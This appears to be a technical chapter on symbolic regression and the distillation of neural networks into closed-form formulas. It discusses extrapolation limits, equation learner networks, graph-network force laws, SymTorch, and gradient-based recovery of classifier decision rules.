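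With enough noise, no method can find the original formula. Fajardo-Fontiveros, Reichardt and colleagues (2022), in *Fundamental limits to learning closed-form mathematical models from data*, compare the true formula with a plain constant. The constant gives the shorter description once the noise exceeds about

$$\sqrt{\frac{VN}{2\Delta+(k-1)\ln N}},$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true formula's output, $k$ here is its number of constants, and $\Delta$ is the extra cost of its structure in nats. For $V=1$, $k=3$ and $\Delta=10$, the limit is about 1.9 with 100 measurements and 16 with 10,000. Recovery can fail at lower noise too, because some other wrong formula may win first.

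### Checks and what they catch

No single check covers all these errors.

| Check | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Largest error on a dense grid | Local failures | Spikes between grid points |
| Interval arithmetic | Every error above the tolerance in the box | Nothing there, but it may reject good formulas |
| Errors in the slope | Deleted ripples | Slow drift over time |
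| Long simulation with fine time steps | Wrong periods, missing or reversed friction | Starting conditions nobody tried |
| Separate errors against network and data | A formula that no longer describes the network | Faults that network and formula share |
| Retraining with other seeds | Terms that depend on the random start | Faults in the data, such as an input that hardly varied |
| Log of deletions and input ranges | Series mistaken for laws, inputs wrongly called irrelevant | Anything nobody wrote down |

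Interval arithmetic calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. For $e^{-10000x}$ on the slice from 0 to 0.001, it gives a range from 0.00005 to 1, which reveals the spike. Checking only the midpoints of 1,000 such slices would find no value above 0.007. However, interval arithmetic can give too wide a range because it treats each appearance of a variable as independent. For $x-x^2$ on $[0,1]$, it gives $[-1,1]$, although the true range is $[0,0.25]$. Cutting the interval into ten slices narrows the result to $[-0.1,0.35]$.

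Networks that fit equally well can yield very different coefficients, as the four softplus networks with different seeds showed. Changing the list of allowed terms can have the same effect. Stoutemyer fitted the same integral twice with powers of $x$ and $\arcsin x$. One fit began with $22.9x-22.1\arcsin x$ and the other with $7.48x-6.7\arcsin x$. Both were accurate to within $5\times10^{-11}$, so the individual coefficients mean little.

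Simulated data can show whether the procedure would have found a feature if it were there. Desmond describes a search for a formula relating the acceleration of stars and gas in galaxies to the pull of the visible matter. The best formulas lacked a feature that a rival theory of gravity predicts at very low accelerations. The search also missed this feature in data simulated from a formula that has it, so its absence from the real results was not evidence against the theory.

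The log can be short. For the pendulum, an entry might read: "Replaced $\sin\theta$ by $\theta-\theta^3/6$ for $\theta$ from −1 to 1; largest error 0.008 in value and 0.04 in slope, both at the ends." Anyone who later finds the cubic in the formula can see that it replaced a sine.

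## Does the simplified formula hold outside the interval?

People often want to use a formula beyond the range of its data, to predict a faster flow or a wider swing. A close fit on the sampling interval does not justify this, because formulas that agree there can differ by any amount elsewhere.

### Many formulas fit the same data

Gao and colleagues give two constructions that prove the point. If $f$ fits the training points $x_1,\dots,x_n$, so does

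$$f(x)+c\prod_{i=1}^{n}(x-x_i)$$

for every constant $c$, because the product is zero at each data point. The second construction works on the whole interval. Let $m$ be the interval's midpoint and $r$ half its width, and add

$$\varepsilon\left(\frac{x-m}{r}\right)^N.$$

Inside the interval, the added term never exceeds $\varepsilon$ because the fraction lies between −1 and 1, but outside it the term grows without limit. For the interval $[-1,1]$ with $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $N=20$, the term is about 0.07 at $x=1.1$ and about 10,500 at $x=2$.

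The removal step deletes terms like this. If $0.01x^{20}$ belongs to the law, deleting it adds an error of at most 0.01 inside the interval but a very large one at $x=2$. If it is an artefact of training, deleting it removes an error of the same size. The term's size on the interval does not show which case applies. Voigt, Kahlmeyer and colleagues (2025) show an artefact of this kind in *Analyzing Generalization in Pre-Trained Symbolic Regression*. They gave data on the force $F=qE$ on an electric charge to a transformer pre-trained to turn data into formulas. It returned $1.01qE+0.002q^4+0.002E^3$, which is fairly accurate near the training data. At $q=E=10$ the formula gives 123 instead of 100, mostly because of the two small terms.

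Smoothness helps a little. If a function is analytic, meaning that it equals its Taylor series near every point, its exact values on an interval determine its continuation outside the interval. But measured values are never exact. *Stable extrapolation of analytic functions* (2016) examines how far such a function can be extrapolated from slightly wrong samples on $[-1,1]$. Once the samples are dense enough, adding more does not reduce the error.

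A rough calculation shows how quickly uncertainty grows outside the interval. Suppose the function has absolute value below 1 inside the ellipse in the complex plane that has foci at ±1 and crosses the real line at ±2.125, and each sample may be off by up to 0.01. If the Chebyshev series is cut off where the truncation error balances the error from its coefficients, the uncertainty is about 0.04 at $x=1.1$, 0.24 at $x=1.5$ and 0.8 at $x=2$. Samples a hundred times more accurate would reduce the last figure only to 0.6.

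### Assumptions that could justify going further

Knowing the function beyond that short distance requires information from outside the data. A known symmetry can be enough, as when the output repeats every $2\pi$ and the data cover one full period, which determines the function everywhere. Other symmetries constrain the function less. Knowing that it is odd, for example, rules out an added $x^{20}$ but not an added $x^{21}$.

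Units of measurement can determine a power law. The period of a pendulum's small swings depends on its length $L$ and the strength of gravity $g$, and the only combination of these with units of time is $\sqrt{L/g}$. For lengths between 0.9 and 1.1 metres, a straight line matches the square root to within 0.13 per cent of the one-metre period. At 4 metres, the line gives 2.5 times that period and the square root gives 2 times. The units show that the square root is correct, which could not be determined from the data. Units cannot determine how the period depends on the angle of swing, because an angle in radians has no units.

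A formula's limiting behavior may also be known from theory. Kahlmeyer and colleagues fitted a polynomial to the first 35 minutes of a cooling object's temperature. The polynomial was accurate over that period, but its later values fell below room temperature, so anyone who knows how objects cool would reject it. The galaxy data in the previous section are a harder case. Desmond explains that under the rival theory of gravity, the factor relating the observed acceleration to the pull of visible matter must approach 1 at high accelerations and $x^{-1/2}$ at low ones, where $x$ is that pull in suitable units. Desmond, Bartlett and Ferreira (2023), in *On the functional form of the radial acceleration relation*, conclude that the data cover too small a range, with too much uncertainty, to demonstrate or rule out a law of this kind. The limits would therefore have to come from the theory being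 tested.

Weaker knowledge is easier to get, such as knowing that an output always rises with some input or stays within certain bounds. In *Shape-constrained Symbolic Regression*, Kronberger, de Franca and colleagues (2021) built such constraints into two algorithms and enforced them with interval arithmetic. On 19 synthetic and four real problems, both algorithms found formulas that obeyed the constraints, while the unconstrained search did not. Constrained polynomials predicted the test data best but were much longer.

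The most direct remedy is to take a few measurements further out, at points where the candidate formulas disagree. Kahlmeyer and colleagues give the example of $x^2$ and $x^2+\log x$. At $x=100$ the logarithm adds only 4.6 to 10,000, a difference that slight noise can hide, but at $x=0.1$ the two formulas give 0.01 and −2.3.

That leaves simplicity, the assumption behind the first equation learner networks.

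### The 2016 equation learner

In Martius and Lampert's network, each hidden layer forms weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs. Some of these sums pass through an identity, sine, cosine or sigmoid unit, and others go in pairs to units that multiply them. The last layer is a plain weighted sum. Because each multiplication unit takes only two values, the network's depth limits the degree of the polynomials it can form.

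Training minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert\psi(x_i)-y_i\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_{l}|W^{(l)}|_1,$$

where $\psi$ is the network and the second sum adds up the absolute values of all its weights. For the first quarter of training $\lambda$ is zero, because weights under a penalty hardly ever change sign and tend to get stuck at zero. The penalty then applies until the last twentieth of training. At that point the program switches it off, holds the tiny weights at zero and lets the others recover, since the penalty has made them too small. Of the networks trained with different settings, Martius and Lampert chose one that ranked well on both held-out error and the number of active units.

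The table compares each network's root-mean-square error with that of an ordinary tanh network inside the training range, in a near zone reaching 1.5 times as far, and in a far zone reaching twice as far. The noise was 0.01.

| Target | Network | Inside | Near | Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | Equation learner | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 |
| | tanh | 0.014 | 0.150 | 0.364 |
| F-2 | Equation learner | 0.01 | 0.013 | 0.026 |
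| | tanh | 0.01 | 0.2 | 0.49 |
| F-3 | Equation learner | 0.01 | 0.047 | 0.35 |
| | Equation learner without cosine | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.011 |
| | tanh | 0.01 | 0.084 | 0.4 |
| Pendulum on a cart | Equation learner | 0.010 | 0.062 | 0.180 |
| | tanh | 0.010 | 0.018 | 0.195 |

For the pendulum, the network found the correct sine. It also extrapolated well for robot arms with three to five joints, when trained on joint angles up to 90 degrees and tested on angles up to 180. Its errors were 0.018 to 0.036, compared with 0.35 to 0.42 for tanh networks.

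F-3 is $\tfrac13\big((1+x_2)\sin(\pi x_1)+x_2x_3x_4\big)$. In nine of ten runs, the network learned an approximation with $x_1(1+x_2)\cos(\beta x_1)$ in place of the sine term. The correct formula is shorter, but selecting for short formulas only works among those that training has found. Removing the cosine units solved the problem, although someone who did not know the answer would have had no reason to remove them.

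The equations for a pendulum on a cart include a division, which the network could not represent. The network still fitted the training range down to the noise, so the problem was not detectable there. Just outside that range, its error was three times that of the tanh network.

F-2 is the most instructive case because its low errors are misleading. It contains the product $x_2\cos\theta$, with $\theta=2\pi x_1+\pi/4$, and the selected network had too few layers to form it. The network combined two waves instead. The formula as printed does not vanish at $x_2=0$, as it should, but with the signs corrected it is presumably

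$$1.21\big(\sin(\theta+0.41x_2)-\sin(\theta-0.41x_2)\big)=2.42\sin(0.41x_2)\cos\theta.$$

This formula has five active units, while the true formula needs at least six, so the preference for simplicity favoured the wrong one. The factor multiplying $\cos\theta$ is 1.77 instead of 2 at $x_2=2$, the edge of the far zone, and 2.4 instead of 4 at $x_2=4$. A formula can therefore do well at twice the training range and still differ from the true one.

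### Division and 40 points from outside

Sahoo and colleagues added division to the output layer in 2018. Their unit returns $a/b$ if $b$ exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and zero otherwise, which prevents huge gradients near $b=0$. The threshold shrinks during training as $1/\sqrt{t+1}$, where $t$ counts passes through the data. After every 50 passes, the network trains for one pass on inputs without known outputs, drawn from the training range and the region beyond it. This pass penalises small or negative denominators and outputs outside ±10. Training therefore gives the network some information about the outer region, as an assumption about the size of the outputs there.

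Sahoo and colleagues also changed how they choose among the trained networks. Without data from outside the training range, they choose the network that minimises the sum of the squared held-out error and the squared number of active units, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. With 40 labelled points from outside the range, they ignore the number of units and weight the errors inside and outside equally. They found that rewarding simplicity was counterproductive when they had these points, perhaps because a correct formula with more terms can be easier to learn. The table shows median errors outside the training range. The last three targets are randomly generated formulas.

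| Target | Chosen by simplicity and held-out error | Chosen with 40 outside points |
|---|---|---|
| F-3 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| F-4 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
| RE2-1 | 0.27 | 0.02 |
| RE2-2 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| RE3-2 | 0.08 | 0.02 |

The new network learned F-3 under either rule, so the outside points were not what fixed the failure of 2016. F-4 is harder, because it has a sine inside a cosine and needs three hidden layers. With $s=\sin(\pi x_1)$, it is

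$$\tfrac12\big(s+\cos(2s\,x_2)+x_2x_3x_4\big).$$

With the 40 points, manual inspection found the right formula in about half of the runs, though even the best run had an error of 0.07. Of the eight random formulas, the outside points clearly helped with the three in the table. Three others were learned equally well with or without them, and the network could not learn the remaining two. Sahoo and colleagues tuned the weights of the selection rule on these same problems, which may make the rule look better than it is. The 40 points also came from the same region as the test, so they extend the evidence only as far as that region.

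On the cart, division reduced the median error outside the interval from 0.17 to 0.06, although one run in ten failed badly. Sahoo and colleagues then used learned equations to control a simulated cart. In two random 20-second runs, one for training and one for selection, the pole mostly stayed within about 45 degrees of hanging straight down. With the learned equations, the cart still swung the pole up and balanced it in most trials, while with an ordinary network it never balanced the pole.

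### Equation learners since 2019

In *Integration of Neural Network-Based Symbolic Regression in Deep Learning for Scientific Discovery*, Kim, Lu and colleagues (2019) trained equation learners on $[-1,1]$ and used the error on $[-2,2]$ to pick out the correct formula. The correct formula's error there tended to be orders of magnitude lower than that of the others. One successful run is therefore enough if this test can identify it. In 20 runs per target with their main penalty, they found $x^2$ in 60 per cent of runs, $x^3$ in 30 per cent and $e^{-x^2}$ in 5 per cent.

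They also joined an equation learner to a network that reads handwritten digits and trained the two together on sums below 15. For sums of 15 or more, the combined network was right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 0.8 per cent when ReLU units replaced the equation learner. The rule to be learned was addition, however, which any linear model would also have extended correctly.

In their test on a mass on a spring, the network learned a rule for stepping the motion forward in time. The rule included the small term $0.0037vz$, where $v$ is velocity and $z$ encodes the spring's stiffness. This term resembles the second-order term in the Taylor series of the motion, and the learned rule followed the true motion more closely than the standard first-order method. A pruning step could easily have deleted the term as negligible, yet a larger term in the same rule, $0.0133z^2$, is probably meaningless.

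A formula with the right kinds of terms can still be inaccurate outside the interval if its constants are wrong. Villeda, Piater and Saveriano (2022), in *Learning and Extrapolation of Robotic Skills using Task-Parameterized Equation Learner Networks*, recovered a test formula's general form, but with $0.543\gamma$ instead of $0.256\gamma$, and the error grew with distance from the trained range. They accept this because a robot's arm has a limited reach, which they use as a bound during training. Deeper networks fitted the demonstrations better but produced erratic curves outside the demonstrated range.

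Work in 2026 has mostly tackled the training problems. Garmaev, Gauché and Fink (2026), in *Complex Equation Learner*, attribute the difficulty of training with division to gradients of opposite sign that cancel across the data, and avoid it by letting the weights take complex values. They trained on 128 points in $[-2,2]$ and tested out to ±4. The mean squared error outside the training interval was at most $10^{-6}$ on all ten formulas. The 2018 type of network had an error of 130 on a simple quadratic, although it was trained on far less data than in its own paper. None of the ten formulas contains a sine, which Garmaev and colleagues say remains hard to learn.

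Results also still depend on the random start. *Field Inversion Symbolic Regression with Embedded Equation Learner* (2026), on correcting turbulence models, tested three network sizes, and each gave three valid results from 14 starts. *A Data-Free Symbolic Regression Approach for Solving Equations* (2026) describes another variant, Informed Equation Learning, which builds in expert knowledge.

### What a Taylor step removes

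When an equation learner extrapolates, it does so because it contains the right functions. Replacing one of them with a polynomial destroys this ability, even if the polynomial matches the function almost perfectly on the interval.

Take the pendulum network of 2016, which learned the sine on $[-2,2]$. The Taylor polynomial of degree 7,

$$x-\frac{x^3}{6}+\frac{x^5}{120}-\frac{x^7}{5040},$$

stays within 0.0014 of $\sin x$ on that interval, well inside a tolerance of 0.01. At $x=4$ it gives −1.38 instead of −0.76, and at $x=6$ it gives −20.7 instead of −0.28. Over the far zone, the substitution would raise the error from 0.016 to about 0.17. That is close to the 0.18 that Martius and Lampert report for support vector regression, a standard curve-fitting method with no knowledge of sines.

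Adding terms widens the range where the polynomial is accurate, but it still diverges from the sine farther out. The sine stays between −1 and 1, while every polynomial except a constant grows without limit in magnitude. The degree-9 polynomial is accurate to 0.01 up to about $x=3.2$, but at $x=10$ it gives 1,448, while the cubic gives −157. A polynomial fitted to the whole interval also diverges outside it.

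Expansion can also help, for instance by turning two tanh units that imitate a parabola back into $x^2$. It therefore replaces one assumption about behavior outside the interval with another, and the error check on the interval cannot detect the change. One precaution is to attempt recognition before expansion and leave sine and exponential units alone unless there is reason to think they are imitations. Another is to evaluate the network and the short formula on an interval twice as wide. If they diverge there, at least one of them is wrong, and the region where they diverge is a good place to take measurements.

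### Must a law extrapolate?

Kahlmeyer and colleagues start from the philosopher Karl Popper's view that a theory becomes trustworthy by surviving tests that could have refuted it. On this view, a formula that only fits existing data explains nothing, and researchers should judge equation-discovery methods by how well their formulas hold outside the training range. They exempt engineering, where the aim is often just to predict accurately within a known range. Their benchmark instead tests whether methods recover known formulas, because data from outside the training range may not distinguish between the candidate formulas.

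Gao and colleagues reply, in effect, that no method can be blamed for what finite data cannot determine. They do not count it as a failure when their formulas differ from the original outside the range. They argue that even Newton's law of gravitation need not be how the world actually works. It is excellent within its domain and fits the rest of physics, and they hold a learned formula to the same standard. They recommend that experts check formulas before use, because a formula can look authoritative but be wrong outside its range.

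The non-uniqueness argument supports Gao and colleagues on what data alone can establish. It also applies to tests outside the interval, because there is always a region beyond the farthest test point, as F-2 illustrates. But some continuations are still more believable than others. Nobody expects a pendulum's equation to acquire an $x^{20}$ term just past the last measurement, and the balanced pole shows that a well-chosen set of functions can keep a formula accurate far outside the interval. Gao and colleagues also rely on this kind of knowledge when they require agreement with established theory.

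The two sides therefore disagree more about what to assume by default than about the mathematics. For a simplified network, it seems right not to assume that the formula holds outside the interval, because several of the simplification steps can change its behaviour there without visibly affecting it inside. Anyone who claims more can name the assumption that justifies the claim, such as a symmetry or a known limit, and report how far outside the interval the formula has passed a test.

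## When is it better to search for a new formula?

The two-unit network that approximates $x^2$ shows the advantage of symbolic distillation, the search for a new formula that gives the same outputs as the network. Rewriting the network as a parabola took two series and an economization step. A search that starts with short formulas tries $x^2$ almost at once and needs only a table of the network's values.

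| | Rewriting | Symbolic distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What it needs | The weights, and units that have usable series | A network one can run, and a function library |
| What makes it hard | Many units, high degrees | Many inputs, long target formulas |

Rewriting the network is more faithful than searching for a new formula because each step stays close to the function the network computes. A search may find no accurate formula, and one that fits the recorded points well may still be inaccurate between them. The final check can be the same for both, though, since a dense grid or interval arithmetic works on any formula.

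Neither route handles large problems well on its own. PySR's developers write that symbolic regression works best with few inputs, and they suggest distillation as a way to extend it to more. This involves distilling small parts of a network instead of the whole.

### Force laws from graph networks

Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*, searched separately for formulas to replace the small networks inside a graph network. For a set of particles, one small network computes a "message" for each pair, the program adds up the messages that reach each particle, and a second small network turns the sum into an acceleration. If each of the two functions had a billion candidate formulas, searching for both together would mean considering $10^{18}$ combinations, while searching separately would mean considering two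 billion candidates.

The messages resemble forces for a mathematical reason. Leave mass aside, and let $\phi$ be the function that turns summed messages $e_k$ into a total force. If it works for one neighbour and for many, then

$$\phi\Big(\sum_k e_k\Big)=\sum_k \phi(e_k),$$

so $\phi$ is linear. When a message has as many components as the force, $\phi$ can be inverted, and every message is the true force multiplied by a fixed matrix.

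This depends on keeping the messages small. The true forces explained at most 4 per cent of the variance in the strongest message components when there were 100 unrestricted components, but at least 94 per cent when there were two or three, one for each dimension of space. A penalty on message size worked nearly as well for springs and gravity-like forces but failed for electric charges.

For springs in two dimensions, the search returned a formula that simplifies to roughly $(0.60\Delta x+1.36\Delta y)(1-1/r)$, apart from a tiny constant. This is one component of the force from a spring of rest length 1.

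Cranmer and colleagues then tried a problem with no known answer, predicting the density around a clump of dark matter from the clumps nearby. After substituting formulas for both small networks, they refitted the constants to the original data, because the errors of the two fits would otherwise add up. The resulting formula had an average error of 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand, but it uses seven constants instead of three.

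They also repeated the training without the densest fifth of the clumps. On the training data, the network's error was 0.063 and the formula's was 0.081. On the excluded clumps, the network's error rose to 0.142, while the formula's rose only to 0.089. The formula predicted the excluded clumps better than the network did, so it was a poor copy of the network there. This makes it more useful as a law but less useful for explaining what the network does.

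### SymTorch

SymTorch, a software package from 2026, automates the procedure for networks written in PyTorch, a common programming library. The user wraps one part of a network, and the package records that part's inputs and outputs. It then runs PySR on the record to find a formula and can replace the part with it. The rest of the network can then continue training.

PySR returns a list of formulas of increasing complexity, and the package picks the one with the highest score,

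$$-\frac{\ln(\text{loss}_j/\text{loss}_{j-1})}{\text{complexity}_j-\text{complexity}_{j-1}}.$$

This scoring method rewards a sharp drop in error for little extra length. The best formula may score only slightly higher than a simpler one. For an inverse-square force, the winning formula, $m_2(\Delta x+0.59\Delta y)/r^3+0.08$, scored 0.35, while a shorter one that gave $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$ equal weight scored 0.34.

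SymTorch repeated the force experiments with four laws and two messages per law. Graph networks with two-component messages yielded the right form for all eight messages, while unrestricted networks did so for only four, although both predicted accelerations about equally well. A low prediction error therefore doesn't show that a network will be easy to distil. Gradually pruning the messages to two components also yielded the right form for all eight, apart from some missing directions and a stray constant.

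Search is also clearly better than rewriting for these networks. Each message function had three hidden layers of 300 ReLU units, so it had over 180,000 weights and no Taylor series at the kinks. The search took about ten minutes on a laptop chip. MorphingNet compared favourably with search programs, but on networks whose units were much better suited to rewriting.

In a second test, the developers distilled networks trained on ten data points and a known physical equation. They were therefore searching for the equation's solution rather than a new law.

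| System | True solution | Distilled formula |
|---|---|---|
| Heat in a rod | $e^{-1.974t}\sin(\pi x)$ | $e^{-1.981t}\sin(3.144x)$ |
| Wave | $\sin(\pi x)\cos(2.105t)$ | $\sin(3.147x)\cos(2.105t)$ |
| Damped oscillator | $1.005\,e^{-2t}\cos(19.90t-0.100)$ | $e^{-2.000t}\cos(19.625t)$ |

The oscillator's formula lacks the small phase shift, and its frequency is too low. The two errors are probably connected, since they cancel at $t\approx0.36$, about a third of the way through the interval.

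The third test used the Lorenz system, a standard example of chaos with three variables, hidden in ten observed quantities. Distillation nearly doubled the squared error in the rates of change, from 8.2 to 15.7, and further training of the surrounding layers reduced it to 12.7. All three errors are below 0.2 per cent of the variance, and the developers report that the distilled version did better than the network on later prediction tasks.

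The formula that matches rates of change most accurately is not always the best one for prediction. In *Optimal Control-Based Falsification of Learnt Dynamics via Neural ODEs and Symbolic Regression* (2026), the formula that matched the rates best had a complexity of 30, but one with a complexity of 23 followed whole trajectories more closely.

A search can also mistake scattered errors for structure. When the developers distilled how a small language model multiplies three-digit numbers, the selected formula was

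$$x_1\Big(x_0+\frac{1}{1.66-31.3\sin x_0}\Big).$$

The plain product $x_0x_1$ was on PySR's list but did not get the highest score. It seems unlikely that the model computes a sine here. The extra term probably fits a few wrong answers.

### Replacing layers of a language model

SymTorch also uses formulas to speed up a language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B. The model has 28 layers, each with a block that expands 1,536 numbers to 8,960 and shrinks them again. For each block, the paper compresses the input to 32 numbers and the output to 8, then searches for eight formulas that predict the 8 from the 32. It replaces the blocks one after another, starting with those whose replacement harmed the model least.

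The measure of quality here is perplexity, which is lower when the model assigns a higher probability to the actual next word. The original model's perplexity was 10.8.

| Blocks replaced | Rise in perplexity | Rise if the blocks are simply skipped | Speed gain | Memory saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.57 | 2.4% | 2.7% |
| 4 | 2.55 | 3.82 | 9.8% | 10.7% |
| 7 | 6.38 | 9.26 | 18.7% | 18.7% |
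| 10 | 19.72 | 40.82 | 28.8% | 26.8% |

The formulas do better than leaving the blocks out, so they capture some of what the blocks do. Most of the loss comes from the compression, which did about as much damage with the original block still running in the middle. The exception is the second layer, where compression alone raised the perplexity by 5 and the formulas raised it by almost 2,000.

The developers conclude that versions with one to seven replaced blocks offer a competitive balance of speed and quality, but their measurements support this only up to four. With seven, the model had a worse perplexity than Llama-3.2-1B, an ordinary small model (17.2 versus 14.2), and was slower (5,578 words or word fragments per second versus 6,048). Perplexities of models with different vocabularies are only roughly comparable. The replacement also doesn't make the model readable, since each formula's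 inputs are mixtures of 1,536 internal values.

### Why a classifier hides its formula

Classifiers pose a problem that neither rewriting nor ordinary distillation solves. Suppose a network learns to separate points with $x_1^2+2x_2^2>1$ from the rest. The labels show only on which side of the boundary a point lies, so the network has no reason to output $x_1^2+2x_2^2$ itself. Its cube or its logarithm would separate the classes just as well. In general, the network computes

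$$F(x)=\operatorname{sigmoid}\big(\phi(g(x))\big),$$

where $g$ is the simple quantity and $\phi$ is some unknown distortion. A faithful simplification of $F$ reproduces the distortion too, and $g$ may never appear.

Wetzel's remedy is to compare directions instead of values. Remove the final sigmoid, which leaves $f=\phi(g)$. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla f(x)=\phi'(g(x))\,\nabla g(x).$$

Applying $\phi$ changes the length of the gradient, the vector of slopes in each input, but keeps its direction, or reverses it everywhere if $\phi$ is decreasing. For example, at the point $(1,\,0.5)$, the gradient of $x_1^2+2x_2^2$ is $(2,2)$, that of its cube is $(13.5,13.5)$, and that of its logarithm is about $(1.33,1.33)$. All three point the same way. The program therefore scales the network's gradients to length 1 and searches for a formula whose scaled gradients match them.

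The converse, that two functions with the same gradient directions encode the same quantity, can fail when the points with equal $g$ form separate pieces, although Wetzel offers a proof that it always holds. For example, the function that equals $x_1^2$ for positive $x_1$ and $2x_1^2$ for negative $x_1$ has the same gradient directions as $x_1^2$ everywhere, but one cannot compute it from $x_1^2$ alone.

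### Six decision rules

Wetzel trained networks with two hidden layers of 1,000 units on 10,000 slightly noisy points for each of six rules. For comparison, Wetzel used the same search program to look for a formula directly from the labels, a method called symbolic classification.

| Rule | Found from gradients | Found from labels |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1^2+2x_2^2>1$ | Same form | Yes |
| $x_1^2+3x_1x_2+2x_2^2>5$ | $0.712x_1+x_2$ | No |
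| $x_1^2+\sin(x_2+x_3)>1$ | Same form | Yes |
| $e^{x_1-x_2}-\pi x_3>1$ | Same form, 3.125 for $\pi$ | Yes |
| $x_1e^{-(x_2^2+x_3^2)/2}>\tfrac15$ | Same form, 0.479 for ½ | No |
| $x_1x_2/D>1$ | $x_1x_2-D$ | No |

In the last row, $D=(x_3-x_4)^2+(x_5-x_6)^2$. Wetzel counts four exact forms and two good approximations, so the gradient method found a suitable formula for all six rules and symbolic classification for three. (The paper prints the second result with a minus sign, but its own expansion of the square requires a plus.)

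The sixth result has a simpler explanation than the Taylor approximation of the division that Wetzel suggests. The quotient $x_1x_2/D$ exceeds 1 exactly when the difference $x_1x_2-D$ exceeds 0, so both formulas have the same boundary and give the same labels. The second result is an approximation, but for positive inputs the true boundary is so nearly straight that a line matches it to within about 2 per cent.

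The gradient search is easier because every point provides a direction, whereas labels help mainly near the boundary. Its formulas also need no symbols for the threshold. However, the table shows the closest match from each list of candidates, which Wetzel could identify only by knowing the answer. The correct formula was usually at the steepest drop in error, but not for the fifth rule.

In a seventh experiment, either of two products was enough to separate the classes, because $x_1x_2$ and $x_3x_4$ were both above 1 in one class and both below 1 in the other. Symbolic classification found $x_1x_2$, but the gradients showed that the network used $x_1x_2+x_3x_4$. This is strong evidence against explaining a network by a formula fitted to its training labels, but weaker evidence against distillation, which could have fitted a formula to the network's output before the sigmoid, including at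 points where one product is large and the other small.

The method can't help with a single input, where a gradient has no direction apart from its sign. It also doesn't recover $\phi$ or the threshold, but once $g$ is known, finding them is a search in one variable. This reduction to one variable also makes the method useful for ordinary regression. For $a/(e^{bx_1+c\sin(dx_2)}+1)$, one can first find $z=x_1+\tfrac cb\sin(dx_2)$ from the gradients and then fit $a/(e^{bz}+1)$.

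### Reading a hidden unit

The argument does not require $f$ to be the network's output. *Closed-Form Interpretation of Neural Network Latent Spaces with Symbolic Gradients* (Patel and Wetzel, 2025) applies it to an internal unit of Siamese networks, which are trained to classify whether two inputs belong together. For example, the task may be to determine whether two snapshots of a moving particle come from the same trajectory. A quantity that stays constant along each trajectory, such as energy, is enough for this.

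In all 12 experiments, the list of candidates contained the right quantity up to sign, scale or small errors in the constants. For a mass on a spring, this was $v^2+x^2$, twice the energy. Other quantities included angular momentum and the spacetime interval of special relativity. For $2\times2$ matrices, the networks tended to learn the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. Patel and Wetzel then gave every matrix in a comparison the same trace, so the network had to learn the determinant instead.

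The sampling interval was a problem here too. Some networks first learned a polynomial approximation, and sampling a wider range fixed this. Another candidate contained $e^{x^2}$ in place of $x^2+\tfrac12x^4$; the two agree to fourth order apart from a constant. All 12 networks passed the information through a single unit, and the method cannot extract a quantity that is spread over several units.

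### Searching layer by layer

The two routes can also work together, with a search for each part and algebra for the whole. Matching the curves of a Kolmogorov–Arnold network to a library is the simplest case. SRNet, from Luo, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring Hidden Semantics in Neural Networks with Symbolic Regression*, does it for whole layers. It approximates the outputs $h_i$ of layer $i$ by

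$$h_i\approx w_i\,f_i(h_{i-1})+b_i,$$

where $w_i$ and $b_i$ are lists of constants and $f_i$ is a single formula for the entire layer. An evolutionary search finds all the $f_i$ together, and substituting each into the next gives one formula for the network.

Because all units in a layer share one $f_i$, only one number effectively passes from each layer to the next. The first formula must combine all the inputs, and the later ones can only transform the resulting number, much like Wetzel's $\phi$. The composed formulas are often hard to read. For $\sin x+\sin(x+x^2)$, Luo and colleagues obtained an accurate formula with six nested sines and cosines, and another of their 12 regression results was too long for the main text. SRNet's formulas matched the networks' classifications on every test point in four of five classification tasks, but on only 76 per cent of test points in the fifth,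 which used 22 features to classify mushrooms.

Simplification afterwards helps with length. For the electric force $q_1q_2/(4\pi\varepsilon r^2)$, with all inputs between 1 and 5, SRNet returned

$$0.022\,u^4+3.22\sin(0.0068u^4-0.00072)+0.0059,\qquad u=1+0.46\ln\frac{q_1q_2}{\varepsilon r^{3/2}}.$$

The sine's argument never exceeds 0.26, so the first term of its series is enough. Replacing the sine with that term lets the two parts merge into $0.044u^4+0.0036$ and introduces an error of at most about 0.009.

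The shorter formula makes an error easier to see. For $q_1=q_2=1$ and $\varepsilon=5$, $u$ reaches zero at $r\approx1.46$ and then turns negative, so $u^4$ grows again and the force increases with distance. Algebra cannot fix this because the search produced a formula with the wrong form. It is better to search again for a formula for the whole force, using the network's values and a library that includes powers of $r$.
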